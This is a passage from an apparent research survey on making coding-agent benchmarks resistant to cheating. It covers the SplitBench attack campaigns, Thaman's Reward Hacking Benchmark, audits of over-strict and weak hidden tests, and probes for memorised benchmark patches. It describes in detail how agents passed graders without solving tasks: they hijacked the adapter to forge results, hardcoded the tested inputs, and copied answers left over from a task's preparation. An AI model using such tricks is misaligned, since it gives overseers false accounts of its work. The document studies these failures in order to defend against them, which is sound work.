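To test that, Houlamy and colleagues told agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 to get a passing verdict without solving the task. Each agent made one attempt per task at each of two levels of knowledge. With limited knowledge, it had the task and a general description of SplitBench. With full knowledge, it could also read the adapter, the grader's code for that task and the other files used in grading, except the file of expected answers.

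| Outcome | Limited knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 180 | 180 |
| Stopped by the model's safeguards | 41 | 12 |
| Completed | 139 | 168 |
| Rejected by SplitBench | 117 (84%) | 126 (75%) |
| Passed without solving the task | 22 | 42 |
| Passed through a flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |
| Passed through a mistake in the conversion | 1 | 1 |
| Passed because the original tests were weak | 14 | 33 |
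| Passed with a faked implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Passed using only public answers | 7 | 5 |

The model's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks ended 53 of the 360 attempts, usually before the agent had built anything, and the percentages exclude these attempts. The safeguards ended more than three times as many attempts at the limited level as at the full level, so the two columns cover different sets of tasks. This may explain some of the difference between 84% and 75%, though reading the grader's code probably helped the agent too.

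Weak tests explain 47 of the 64 passes, spread over 34 tasks. In these, the agent met the conditions that the original tests check, and the original grader would usually have accepted the work too. Another 12 passes relied on published answers the agent remembered or found online. One of the two conversion mistakes left the answer in a comment in the chess task. In the other, the task asked for a package server, but the converted grader never checked the one the agent set up. The reviewing agent had approved both conversions.

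None of the 307 completed attempts succeeded by exploiting a flaw in SplitBench itself. If attacks of this kind succeeded 1% of the time and the attempts were independent, the chance that all 307 would fail would be about 5% (0.99³⁰⁷). But one model made every attempt, and it probably tried similar things each time. Its instructions also prohibited it from escaping the container, gaining extra privileges, or attacking the network controls or the host. The researchers reviewed the code for the network controls and the container settings separately. The attempts are therefore good evidence that SplitBench's method of comparing answers resists attack, but much weaker evidence that its containers do.

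For a more direct comparison with ordinary grading, the researchers ran a smaller campaign with the same attacker against the original graders. The safeguards stopped 264 of the 360 attempts. Of the 96 that finished, 71 passed without solving the task. SplitBench rejected the files from 55 of those 71 attempts. The other 16 passed both systems by exploiting weak tests or using public answers.

The campaign covered tasks from DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.0. Of the two, only Terminal-Bench 2.0 runs its tests in the agent's container. Terminal-Bench 3.0 runs them in a separate container, so attacks that depend on altered tools or leftover programs would probably fail there.

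### What the grader still cannot tell

The three *faked implementations* show what comparing values can miss. The adapter has to load the agent's code to call it, so the code can take over the adapter. In one task, the agent was supposed to add statistics over a moving window of data to the software library narwhals. Its submission instead passed the tests' calls to pandas, another library that already calculates these statistics. The returned numbers were right, but narwhals still lacked the feature.

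In another task, the agent had to make a web library reject header values that contain line breaks, which attackers can use to insert their own headers. The submission didn't fix the library. It took over the adapter, checked the inputs for line breaks, and reported that the library had rejected the inputs that contained them. In the third task, the submission prevented the tests from running and wrote the adapter's output itself. The agent could infer the expected outcomes, such as an error or a blocked call, from the task and the grader's code.

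The original graders rejected all three only because the agents had written their code to take over SplitBench's adapter. Code that targeted the original test runner could have changed the recorded outcomes.

Split verification is weakest when the right outputs are easy to predict. Ten tests that each return "accepted" or "rejected" have only 1,024 possible sets of answers, and an agent that understands the task may need only one guess. The same agent would find it much harder to predict the output of a program that transforms a long, random file. A designer can make forgery harder by choosing tests whose outputs take substantial work to produce, and by reading the submitted code when the task requires a particular method.

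SplitBench still relies on some reported test results. When an agent adds a feature to an existing project, regression tests check that the old functions still work, and a DeepSWE task can have thousands of them. Converting them all would have taken too much work, so 87 of the 112 converted DeepSWE tasks accept the outcomes that the original test runner reports. A submission could add the new feature correctly, break something else and forge the regression results. It could not pass through forgery alone, because the grader still compares the values for the new feature. Converting the most important regression tests would reduce the risk with less work than converting all of them.

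Tasks that end in a running service don't fit the design, because SplitBench, like Harbor's separate grading mode, carries over only files. A designer can sometimes change the task so that the agent submits the server's files and a command to start it. That doesn't work if the task is to repair a live system without stopping it.

Speed targets are hard to check because the submission controls the container it runs in, including any timer there. A timer on the host would be harder to manipulate, but it would also count the time taken to start the container and adapter. For a program that finishes in a few milliseconds, those delays could hide a real improvement. Thaman's benchmark scores speed using a grader that times the program and ignores any time the agent reports. That measurement is reliable only if the program can't interfere with the timer.

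### Other ways to keep the verdict away from the submission

Rewardkit is Harbor's package for writing graders. According to Harbor's documentation, it runs a task's checks against the agent's work and writes the score to a file in the container. Rewardkit's Worker is also based on the idea that submitted code should not report its own result. It lets a check run that code in the container as an ordinary user.

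Because the answers stay in that container, their protection depends on the task's image and the operating-system kernel as well as on file permissions. Houlamy and colleagues list further gaps. All of a task's tests share one container, so one test can affect another. The Worker limits running time and output size but leaves memory, processor use and network access to the container's settings. The Worker's design document also warns that submitted code can still fool a grader that treats the program's exit code as the verdict.

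The Worker is probably easier to adopt, because an author can apply it to one check at a time without changing the rest of the task. It would stop a submission from reading a properly protected answer file or rewriting the grader's score. But if the author still accepts the submitted program's own report of success, that report could be false even with the Worker in place.

MirrorCode is closer to SplitBench. Houlamy and colleagues describe it as a benchmark in which agents rebuild programs from their behaviour, and the outputs are compared outside the containers that run the agent's code. It covers only programs whose output must match a reference. These tasks suit split verification well because a whole program already takes inputs and returns outputs. The grader doesn't have to load the agent's code into an adapter, as SplitBench does for a library, so the submission has less grading code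 it could take over. Most DeepSWE tasks require changes inside an existing project and need more work to fit the same pattern.

The Reward Hacking Benchmark applies the idea to tasks Thaman wrote for the purpose, in which agents clean data, search server logs, speed up programs and rebuild damaged datasets. The benchmark scores correctness and cheating separately, because an agent can cheat and still reach the right answer. A run counts as an exploit if its logs record behaviour such as reading protected information, changing the grader or inventing the output of an earlier step. A manual check confirmed exploits in 47 of 50 flagged runs and found none in 50 unflagged runs.

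Thaman compared an ordinary environment with a hardened one that had four added measures. The agent could see only the files it needed. It had to carry random names or values from one step to the next, so it couldn't prepare a plausible file in advance. The grader checked intermediate results as well as the final one. The grader also ran outside the sandbox, recalculated the expected outputs and failed anything in the wrong format.

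| Environment | Runs with an exploit | Reduction from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6.5% | |
| Random intermediate values | 5.2% | 20% |
| Checks on each step | 4.4% | 32% |
| Fewer readable files | 4.1% | 37% |
| Stricter boundary around the grader | 3.8% | 42% |
| All four measures | 0.8% | 88% |

If the four measures had worked independently, together they would have cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to about 1.3% (6.5% × 0.80 × 0.68 × 0.63 × 0.58). The measured rate was lower, which fits Thaman's conclusion that the measures complement one another. An agent that finds one shortcut closed may take another, so a measure can look weaker alone than as part of a set.

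Hardening the environment barely reduced the agents' honest performance. They completed 83.2% of the tasks in the baseline and 82.8% in the hardened environment, a difference well within chance. In one example that shows why, an agent running on OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log. In the baseline, it found a folder left over from the task's preparation and copied the identifiers from a file there. In the hardened environment, where that folder had been removed, the same agent searched the log and solved the task.

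The effect of moving the grader is harder to isolate. Thaman says in one place that the baseline grader runs outside the agent's sandbox and in another that it sits beside the agent's files. The 42% reduction also reflects stricter rules on file formats and protection for the grader's files, so it can't be credited to the grader's location alone. The exploit rate counts attempted exploits, including unsuccessful ones, so a drop from 6.5% to 0.8% doesn't mean that false passes fell by the same proportion.

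Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, with more data and tighter limits but the same shortcuts available, and all 13 models took the shortcuts more often. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 0% to 1.8%, and o3's from 11.8% to 19.6%. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and the hardened environment's 0.8% rate may not hold for newer agents on longer tasks.

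## Writing hidden tests that are fair and hard to pass by a shortcut

A tamper-proof grader will still give wrong scores if its tests check the wrong things. Hidden tests are harder to get right than visible ones because the agent can't find out what they require. If the task text leaves out a requirement, such as the exact wording of an error message, a developer could ask a colleague or read the test, but an agent facing hidden tests has to guess, so passing depends partly on luck.

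*Relic* (2026), a paper on teams of agents, argues that a designer may hide test cases but not requirements. If the task asks for a program that reads any valid JSON file, a JSON file the agent has never seen is a fair test. If the task asks for JSON and CSV but the hidden tests also require YAML, the designer has added a requirement without telling the agent. Likewise, a request for an error log doesn't justify a test that accepts only one exact message.

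### Correct work that fails and wrong work that passes

A hidden test is *over-strict* if it rejects correct work, often because it checks a detail the task never stated, and *weak* if it accepts work that does not solve the task. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) calls a task valid only if every solution that satisfies the instructions passes and every other solution fails.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a SWE-bench Pro task whose hidden tests are too strict. The agent has to write table-of-contents entries as lines of text. The task specifies the spacing down to the character, and its examples put one space before the first vertical bar. The hidden tests require two, so an agent that follows the examples fails.

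More often, the task leaves out something the tests require. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, a user asks for type information to appear in diagrams. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears in the developer's fix but not in the task. If the agent gives its function another name, the test file can't load. In a task from SymPy, a mathematics library, the developer's pull request fixed three problems, but the task describes only one. OpenAI found that models often fixed that one correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

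An over-strict test can even penalise better code. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) describes tests in BaxBench, a benchmark that scores code on whether it works and whether it is secure. Some of the ordinary tests use five-character passwords or card numbers that fail the standard validity check, so a program that rejects short passwords or invalid cards fails them.

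In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent must count the tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model reads) in a dataset and write the total to a file. The test is weak because it checks only that the right number appears somewhere in the file. Houlamy and colleagues report that one attacking agent passed by writing a file containing every number below ten million.

### OpenAI's two audits

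In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. These were the tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and a further team rechecked every problem they raised. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138:

- 35.5% had tests that required a particular implementation, as in the pylint task.
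- 18.8% had tests for functions that the task never mentioned, as in the SymPy task.
- 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500 in the benchmark. That rate can't be applied to the other 362, because OpenAI chose the 138 from tasks that a strong model kept failing, and over-strict tests are one reason for such failures. But all 138 had already passed OpenAI's 2024 check, in which three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks.

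A model that passes an over-strict test may also be remembering the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The test for one of them required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it knew the name from Django's later release notes.

OpenAI's July 2026 audit covered the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and earlier attempts by models, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then had those 286 reviewed in two ways:

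- Investigator agents based on Codex searched each repository, ran its tests and studied how models had failed. After several independent passes, a researcher made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five software engineers reviewed each task. They formed a view from the task text, the tests and the reference solution before seeing the filter's analysis. This review judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

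OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall, counting over-strict tests, missing requirements, misleading instructions and weak tests. The reviewers disagreed most about weak tests, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%.

Neither review examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true number could be higher. But the engineers saw only tasks that a filter had already marked as suspect, which may have made them more likely to find fault. None of the 286 tasks had "not broken" as its most common label.

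By then, the best models were passing 80.3% of the benchmark. If 30% of the tasks are broken, these models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests would explain some of those passes, and lucky guesses or remembered fixes could explain others. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro.

### Finding over-strict tests without a panel of engineers

It is easier to show that a test is too weak than that it is too strict. One wrong solution that passes proves the test is weak. But when a solution fails, the solution itself may be wrong, so someone has to compare it with a task description written in ordinary language to tell whether the test is at fault.

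*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) tried to automate that judgment. It prompted two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to imagine competent developers who had read the task but not the tests, and to decide whether every correct fix those developers might write would pass. The models received the task text and the tests, but not the repository or the reference solution. A task counted as over-strict only if both models labeled it that way.

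On 206 tasks already known to be over-strict or fair, the pair caught 89% of the over-strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. These were all clear cases, so the pair's accuracy on borderline tasks is unknown. Its false-alarm rate on SWE-bench Pro is also unknown, because the fair tasks all came from SWE-bench Verified. Across the full benchmarks, the pair flagged 117 of the 500 Verified tasks (23%) and 258 of the 731 public Pro tasks (35%). On Verified, the 30 best public submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest.

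Flagged tasks could just be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu also ran an experiment. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the disputed requirements, and kept a loosened test only if the unrepaired code still failed it and the reference solution and other previously passing patches still passed it. They then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed the fail-to-pass tests but had not broken any existing behaviour, and 61% now passed.

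Loosening a test can let some failed patches pass, even if the original test was fair. To measure this effect, the researchers had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of 417 failed patches then passed. Most of these came from five tasks. In four of them, the patches that the researchers read had fixed the reported case but missed a related one, so the original tests had correctly rejected them.

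If every newly passing patch were correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, and 28 of them would change rank, by up to ten places. Aggarwal and Hu present these gains as upper bounds. The model that loosened the tests was also one of the judges, so the experiment isn't independent of them.

Judges that can't see the repository will also misjudge what the task leaves open, since the existing code may settle details that the task description doesn't. *SpecGuard* (2026) examined 349 SWE-bench tasks with a disputed check and recorded what a person would need to know to resolve each dispute. The answer depended on how the surrounding framework behaves in 202 tasks (58%), and on the test's stated inputs alone in only 81 (23%).

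However, when METR asked project maintainers to review patches that had failed SWE-bench Verified's tests, the maintainers found a valid patch for only 1 of 27 issues. The sample is small, and maintainers can reject a patch for its style as well as its behaviour. The patches also came from models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, which failed many tasks for reasons other than faulty tests. Failures in the 30 best submissions are concentrated on the flagged tasks, with 2,434 failed patches on those 117 tasks and 812 on the 296 that neither judge flagged. Faulty tests probably account for a growing share of failures as agents improve, which Dan and colleagues also report.

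### How often wrong solutions pass

Houlamy and colleagues found that 34 of the 180 tasks converted to SplitBench had weak tests that let an attacker pass without solving the task. Of the 68 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, 29 had weak tests, compared with only 5 of the 112 from DeepSWE. The next table lists some of the 34 tasks, with a stronger test for each.

| What the task asked for | What the test checked | What passed | A stronger test |
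|---|---|---|---|
| A token count in a file | The right number appears somewhere | Every number below ten million | The file contains that number and nothing else |
| One file that runs as both Python and C | Three fixed inputs | A table of three answers | Inputs drawn at grading time |
| A way to save a map index and load it again | Saving and loading within one process | A pointer to the original object in memory | Save in one process and load in a new one |
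| Numbers recovered from inside a model | A condition on each recovered row | One empty row | Check the number and length of the rows first |
| A secret removed from a repository | Standard Git commands no longer show it | A secret hidden from those commands but still stored | Search everything the repository stores |

The attackers had instructions to cheat, and on 20 of the 34 tasks, only an agent that had read the grader's code succeeded. The results therefore show that at least 34 tasks have a shortcut, but not how often ordinary agents take one. A different attacker might have found shortcuts in more tasks.

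SWE-bench Pro still had weak tests after a major repair by Dan and colleagues, whose revised version, V2, has 642 tasks. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, sampled 100 of these and had Claude Sonnet 5.5 try to pass each one with a wrong fix, once seeing only what the agent normally sees and once with access to the tests. It succeeded on 23. One wrong fix was supposed to rewrite database queries but contained a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another was a security option that blocked only the two arguments used in the tests.

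Rajan counted a fix as wrong only if it failed an extra test that the reference solution passed. Models made all these judgments, and no person labelled the cases. Some of the extra tests may be too strict, which would make the count of 23 too high. The count could also be too low, because another 35 tasks had a passing fix that the audit could neither confirm as wrong nor rule out.

A stronger attacker can also find more patches that pass the tests but behave differently from the reference solution. On 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4 found such a patch for 22.4% of tasks and Sonnet 5.5 for 57.8%. A different patch can still be a valid fix. The rates fall to 8.2% and 21.8% when only differences on inputs described in the issue are counted.

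An agent trying to write a bad fix may write a correct one. For the Django login task, Sonnet 4 produced two supposed cheats that differed from the reference solution only by a trivial change in wording. Three of the 14 tasks that first looked vulnerable had only false alarms of this kind, and Rajan removed them after comparing the patches with the reference.

Wrong passes seem much rarer in ordinary runs, though estimates vary widely. Rajan checked 1,344 passing patches by leading models on DeepSWE and confirmed that 12 (0.9%) were wrong. According to the same paper, *TestJack* (2026), an automated audit that writes new tests for passing submissions, rejected 43.5% of the DeepSWE passes it examined.

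The two audits used different models, runs and standards of proof. Rajan required a difference on a stated requirement and for three model reviews to agree, and calls the 12 a lower bound. *TestJack* can also reject work for missing a requirement that the task only implies. If most models miss such a requirement, *TestJack* treats it as ambiguous. That rule protects agents from some unfair rejections, but most models can also miss a requirement that is clear.

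Weak tests also do damage when developers use them to select training data. Rajan examined 873 agent runs from a set used to train an open coding model. Every patch had passed its tests, but a model review classified 60 (6.9%) as wrong fixes. One of these patches handled only the exact path that the test used.

### What maintainers thought of passing patches

Tests can pass patches that a project's maintainers would not accept. In a review published in March 2026, METR asked four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three projects in SWE-bench Verified, to judge 296 patches by five AI models. Of these, 265 had passed the tests, and the other 31 were the failed patches described earlier. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a patch. They either accepted it or requested changes, and gave their main reason.

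Maintainers also disagree with one another and with past decisions, so METR gave them 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR then expressed each model's result as a share of that 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. By this measure, the maintainers' scores were about 24 points below the benchmark's, and METR concluded that the maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the patches that passed the benchmark.

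Better tests might have caught some of the rejected patches, which failed to fix the issue or broke other code. The maintainers rejected others for code-quality problems that tests of behaviour can't measure, such as long-winded code or a style that didn't match the project. The agents also had only one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, unlike most human contributors. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR warns that later models may do better.

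### Repairing the tests and the task text

The repair of SWE-bench Pro shows how much work this takes. After automated audits picked out suspect tasks, 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the repair. Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 original tasks and discarded 89.

| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require something the task never states | 119 | 22 |
| The task contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
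| The task gives away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| The tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| The grading setup or container decides the score | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The task text should state every name, file path, message, order and format that the tests depend on. In one task, the tests expected an application to appear as "Sample", but agents that followed the instructions reported "Sample.app". The engineers added a sentence saying that the program removes the ".app" ending. Their general rule was to state any behaviour that the reference solution adds and a hidden test checks, but not how the solution implements it.

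*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* describes a check for missing requirements. Three models from different developers read each specification alongside the hidden tests, without the reference solution, and all three had to agree that the specification contained enough information. They could accept hard tasks, and no blind attempt had completed the work described in 575 of the accepted specifications. But the reviewers had seen the tests, so they may have read into a specification a requirement that an agent would miss.

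The next step is to make the tests check behaviour. Aggarwal and Hu describe a Django task in which a date form crashes if somebody submits an enormous year. The issue asks only that the crash stop, but the hidden test requires the form code to return the exact string "0-0-0". The existing code already returns other invalid dates as the user submitted them, so a fix that does the same is reasonable, yet it fails. Suppose there is also a bad fix that replaces the enormous year with today's date. Three possible tests would treat these fixes differently:

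| Test | Returns "0-0-0" | Returns the submitted values | Returns today's date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output is exactly "0-0-0" | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| The code does not crash | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The form tells the user that the date is invalid | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The first test is too strict and the second is too weak. The third, which checks what a user of the form would notice, passes the good fixes and fails the bad one.

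The designer then needs wrong solutions that the tests must reject. Useful ones include a submission that handles only the example in the task, one that returns a constant, and one that fixes the reported case but not closely related cases. Whenever a wrong solution passes, the designer adds a case it fails and runs the reference solution on that case too. Rajan did this for 324 wrong fixes found in training data and produced a working test for 290 of them.

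New tests need to be run because they are often wrong. In an earlier experiment, 65 of 105 model-written tests (61.9%) failed on the reference solution, for reasons such as a wrong import path or a misreading of what the function should do. Asking a model whether a test would catch a particular wrong fix was also unreliable. Rajan could check 61 of the model's "yes" answers by running the code, and 31 were right.

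The last step is to run the hidden tests on correct solutions written by people who have not seen the reference solution. The reference solution can't reveal an over-strict test, because the test was usually written to fit it. Dan and colleagues gave each edited task to a second engineer who had seen neither the original version nor the reference solution, and kept the edit only if that engineer's work passed the hidden tests.

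One such solution will still fail to expose many over-strict tests. If a test rejects 30% of correct solutions, a single independent solution has a 70% chance of passing it, which leaves the problem undetected. With five independent solutions, the chance that all pass falls to about 17% (0.7⁵). Five runs of one model are less likely to expose the problem, because they may all make the same choice. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged four tasks that had been labelled fair on earlier evidence. The tests in each did require one arbitrary choice, such as an exact error message, but nearly every leading agent had happened to make that choice.

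### Why fixing one fault can cause the other

Loosening a test accepts more correct solutions, but it can also accept wrong ones. In one pylint task, the loosened test accepts any absolute file path that mentions pylint, so a made-up path would pass. Tightening a test excludes some shortcuts, but it may also require a detail that the task doesn't specify. A designer who fixes only the reported fault can therefore make the other one worse.

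Changing the task text instead keeps the tests as strict as they were, but it can give away the answer. One instruction in SWE-bench Pro specified which block of code to change inside a decryption function. The repaired version gives only the error the application should raise. This kind of rewording doesn't work if a test depends on how the developer happened to write the fix, because the text would have to describe the fix. Dan and colleagues discarded such tasks.

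V2's engineers never edited a test to fit an instruction, and they wrote almost no new tests. This protected V2 from carelessly loosened tests, but it left the engineers few ways to strengthen weak ones, and they discarded 33 of the 34 tasks whose main fault they identified as weak or incidental tests. Rajan's attacker tried to write a wrong solution that would pass the tests for each of 100 sampled tasks and succeeded on 23, which suggests that many weak tests remained. Such an attack finds weak tests more directly than judging faults flagged by audits, which is mostly what the engineers did.

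## Keeping tests off the public web and out of training data

Even a fair, well-protected test can give a misleading score if the model learned the answer in training. To prevent this, the designer has to control where the tasks, tests and solutions appear and who receives them.

### How hidden tests become known

When a task comes from a public pull request, the fix is on GitHub and in other people's copies of the project, and the release notes often describe it. After the benchmark is released, solutions spread further as people discuss difficult tasks on forums and publish records of agent runs, which contain a working patch when the run succeeds. If the designer later withdraws the dataset, copies on other sites remain.

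*Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023) points out that testing a closed model can also leak test data, because the company running the model receives every test prompt and may keep it for training. With a coding agent, the company receives the task description, every file the agent opens and the patch it writes. The hidden tests stay with the grader unless the designer also asks a model to judge the work or check the tests for faults.

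Jacovi and colleagues would treat test data as contaminated if a crawler or a model provider could have collected it. They apply the same rule to models trained on another model's output, since a contaminated model can pass on what it learned.

### What OpenAI's probes found

In February 2026, OpenAI reported a test for memorised answers to SWE-bench Verified, in which GPT-5 questioned three other models about every task. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's identifier, description, tests and reference solution, and 15 turns to draw details out of the other model by varying its prompts. A judge model rated how much new, task-specific information each reply contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the examples they published.

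| Model | Task | What the published prompt supplied | What the model reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | django-11451 | The identifier and part of the issue's title | The two added lines, though in the wrong place |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | astropy-13236 | The identifier and the behaviour that the fix removed | The file, the function, a code comment and the four lines of code below it |
| Gemini 3 Flash | django-11099 | The identifier | Details of the issue, and the patch with its exact line numbers |

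The Gemini example is the most convincing, because nobody could work out a patch from a task number. The fix changes the end of two search patterns so that a username can't end with a line break, and Gemini gave both correctly.

The Claude example is weaker evidence. That fix only deletes code, so everything Claude quoted was already in Astropy's public source. Claude had clearly memorised part of the project, but it could have done so without seeing the pull request or the benchmark.

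OpenAI concluded that all three models had seen at least some of the problems and solutions in training. It did not publish the share of tasks each model remembered, so we can't tell from the probes how many points memory added to a score. A model may also recall a patch during 15 turns of questioning but never use it while working on the task. The clearest link between memory and a score is that GPT-5.2 used Django's release notes to supply a parameter name that the tests required.

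The Decoder notes that OpenAI may also have had a strategic reason to abandon the benchmark, because contamination can make rival models look better. But OpenAI's own model was among the three examples, and readers can compare the published replies with the real patches.

### Finding the edited files without seeing the code

Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan tested memory less directly in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (December 2025). They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the text of an issue, without the code or a list of files, and asked which files the fix would change. A model that had not seen the project before would have little evidence beyond any file names in the issue.

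The researchers used all 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and three comparison sets. For the first, they took 500 issues from five Python projects in BeetleBox, a collection of bug reports, and replaced any that were too vague to act on. The other two contain 109 and 50 recent issues from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding new tasks. Each cell below gives the result for Claude 3.5, then Claude 3.7.

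| Source of the issues | Named every edited file | Named at least one |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 65%, 63% | 73%, 71% |
| BeetleBox | 12%, 12% | 43%, 45% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 17%, 19% | 35%, 39% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 12%, 8% | 34%, 30% |

Prathifkumar and colleagues say the models are almost six times better at naming every edited file on Verified than on BeetleBox, but their percentages give a ratio of about 5.3. The ratio for naming at least one file is only about 1.6 or 1.7.

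The size of the fixes probably explains part of this difference. On Verified, the two columns are close together, which suggests that most fixes change a single file. On BeetleBox they are far apart, so many fixes must change several files. Naming all of those files is harder, even for a model that knows the project well. The paper doesn't compare fixes of equal size, so the sixfold figure overstates how much the result depends on memory.

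The models also did better when they received a list of the project's files. Claude 3.5 then named at least one edited file for 87% of the January SWE-rebench issues, compared with 84% on Verified. But on the stricter measure it still scored much higher on Verified, with 76% compared with 43% on the SWE-rebench issues. The results suggest that the models knew these projects unusually well, and perhaps the individual fixes too. Both models are now old, and the experiment did not measure whether this knowledge helped them pass the tests.

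### How much memory adds to a score

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested four newer models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and came closer to measuring the effect on scores. In their first experiment, they revealed each Verified issue a piece at a time and had people judge whether the model supplied details it had not been given. Every model did so on more than 65% of the tasks, though that count includes replies that named only a file or function, which a model could guess. On more than 18% of tasks, the replies included parts of the patch or details of the tests.

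The researchers then disguised the repositories. They reworded each issue, renamed the project's own files and functions, reordered the code within files, and rewrote code near the bug without changing what it did. For example, Django's `QuerySet` class might become `LedgerSuite`. An agent that understands the code should still be able to fix the bug, but one that relies on remembered names will have trouble finding it.

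On Verified, the disguise lowered scores by 6.0 to 14.4 points, and renaming lowered them the most of the four changes. On SWE-rebench tasks created after the models' release, scores held steady, although the agents needed more steps. This makes it less likely that the disguise simply made tasks harder. However, the lost points reflect general familiarity with famous projects as well as remembered fixes, and that familiarity isn't cheating, since a developer who knows Django well has the same advantage.

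Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview is more reassuring. According to two pages of unofficial notes on the card, *Benchmark Contamination* and a companion page on SWE-bench, Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead after Anthropic removed tasks with patches that looked memorised, however strictly it set the threshold. A Claude model estimated how likely each submitted patch was to be memorised by looking for copied code and distinctive comments, discounting similarities that any competent solution would have. If any model's patch was flagged, Anthropic removed that task from every model's score.

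That is good evidence that copied patches don't explain the model's lead. It is weaker evidence about the absolute scores, because this filter looks for copied text. A model that remembers only which file to change, or the name of a required parameter, can write an original patch and still have an unfair advantage.

### What the defences keep out

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classifies contamination by the defence it gets past, and each common defence misses some kind. The paper argues that a private test set stops only direct copies of the tasks. The model may still have trained on the material the designer built them from, which for a coding task is usually the project and its pull request.

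| Defence | Does it keep out copies of the benchmark? | Does it keep out the original fix? | What ends the protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out split built from public projects | Yes | No | A leak, or a provider that trains on test prompts |
| Newly written tasks, kept private | Yes | There is no public fix | The same, or the project later makes a similar change |
| Tasks dated after training | Yes, for models trained earlier | Yes, for the same models | Training of the next model |
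| Encrypted files | Only from automatic crawlers | No | Anyone who reposts the plain text |
| Marker strings | Only if developers filter for them | No | Copies that lack the marker |

### Held-out splits

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, divided 1,865 tasks into three sets, with no project in more than one:

- The public set has 731 tasks from 11 projects, and anyone can download it.
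- The held-out set has 858 similar tasks from 12 other public projects. The researchers keep these tasks private so that they can later check whether models have been fitted to the public set.
- The commercial set has 276 tasks from 18 private codebases that the researchers obtained from startups. They publish scores on it, but for legal reasons can't release the code.

The public and held-out sets use only projects with *copyleft* licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected companies to leave such code out of training to avoid legal trouble. But the licence doesn't stop a crawler from downloading the code, and a developer can accept the legal risk. When OpenAI ran its probes on SWE-bench Pro, it found some contamination, but far fewer cases than on Verified, and no model reproduced a complete patch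 word for word. The licences may have helped, but the tasks are also newer and their patches longer, which makes them harder to memorise.

In September 2025, GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the commercial ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% and 9.1%. These gaps can't be attributed to contamination, because business software may be harder to work on. The held-out set is a better comparison because its tasks resemble the public ones, though different projects can still differ in difficulty.

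Random assignment would remove that problem. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting contamination, advises benchmark designers to reserve a random share of the tasks before release. With sets as large as SWE-bench Pro's and a model that solved about half of each, the two scores would have to differ by roughly 5 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Contamination could also cause smaller gaps, but the comparison would not reliably detect them.

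A held-out set also becomes less private each time somebody uses it to test a closed model. Jacovi and colleagues recommend refusing to test models whose providers won't promise to exclude the prompts from training. That protects the tasks but leaves those models without scores. In practice, designers who want to compare the leading systems have to rely on the providers' promises.

### Newly written tasks

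A designer can avoid published fixes by having engineers invent new changes to existing projects. DeepSWE has 113 such tasks across 91 repositories, with tests written for each task. None of the changes had been merged into the projects. However, the benchmark is public, so the protection weakens as developers train new models.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) combines new tasks with a held-out split. Engineers from Toptal, a freelance network, wrote 100 change requests for software they knew well. They couldn't use a bug that somebody had already fixed in public, or any code from an employer or client. They could start from an open issue, but had to write the solution themselves, without AI. The researchers published 24 tasks and kept 76 private.

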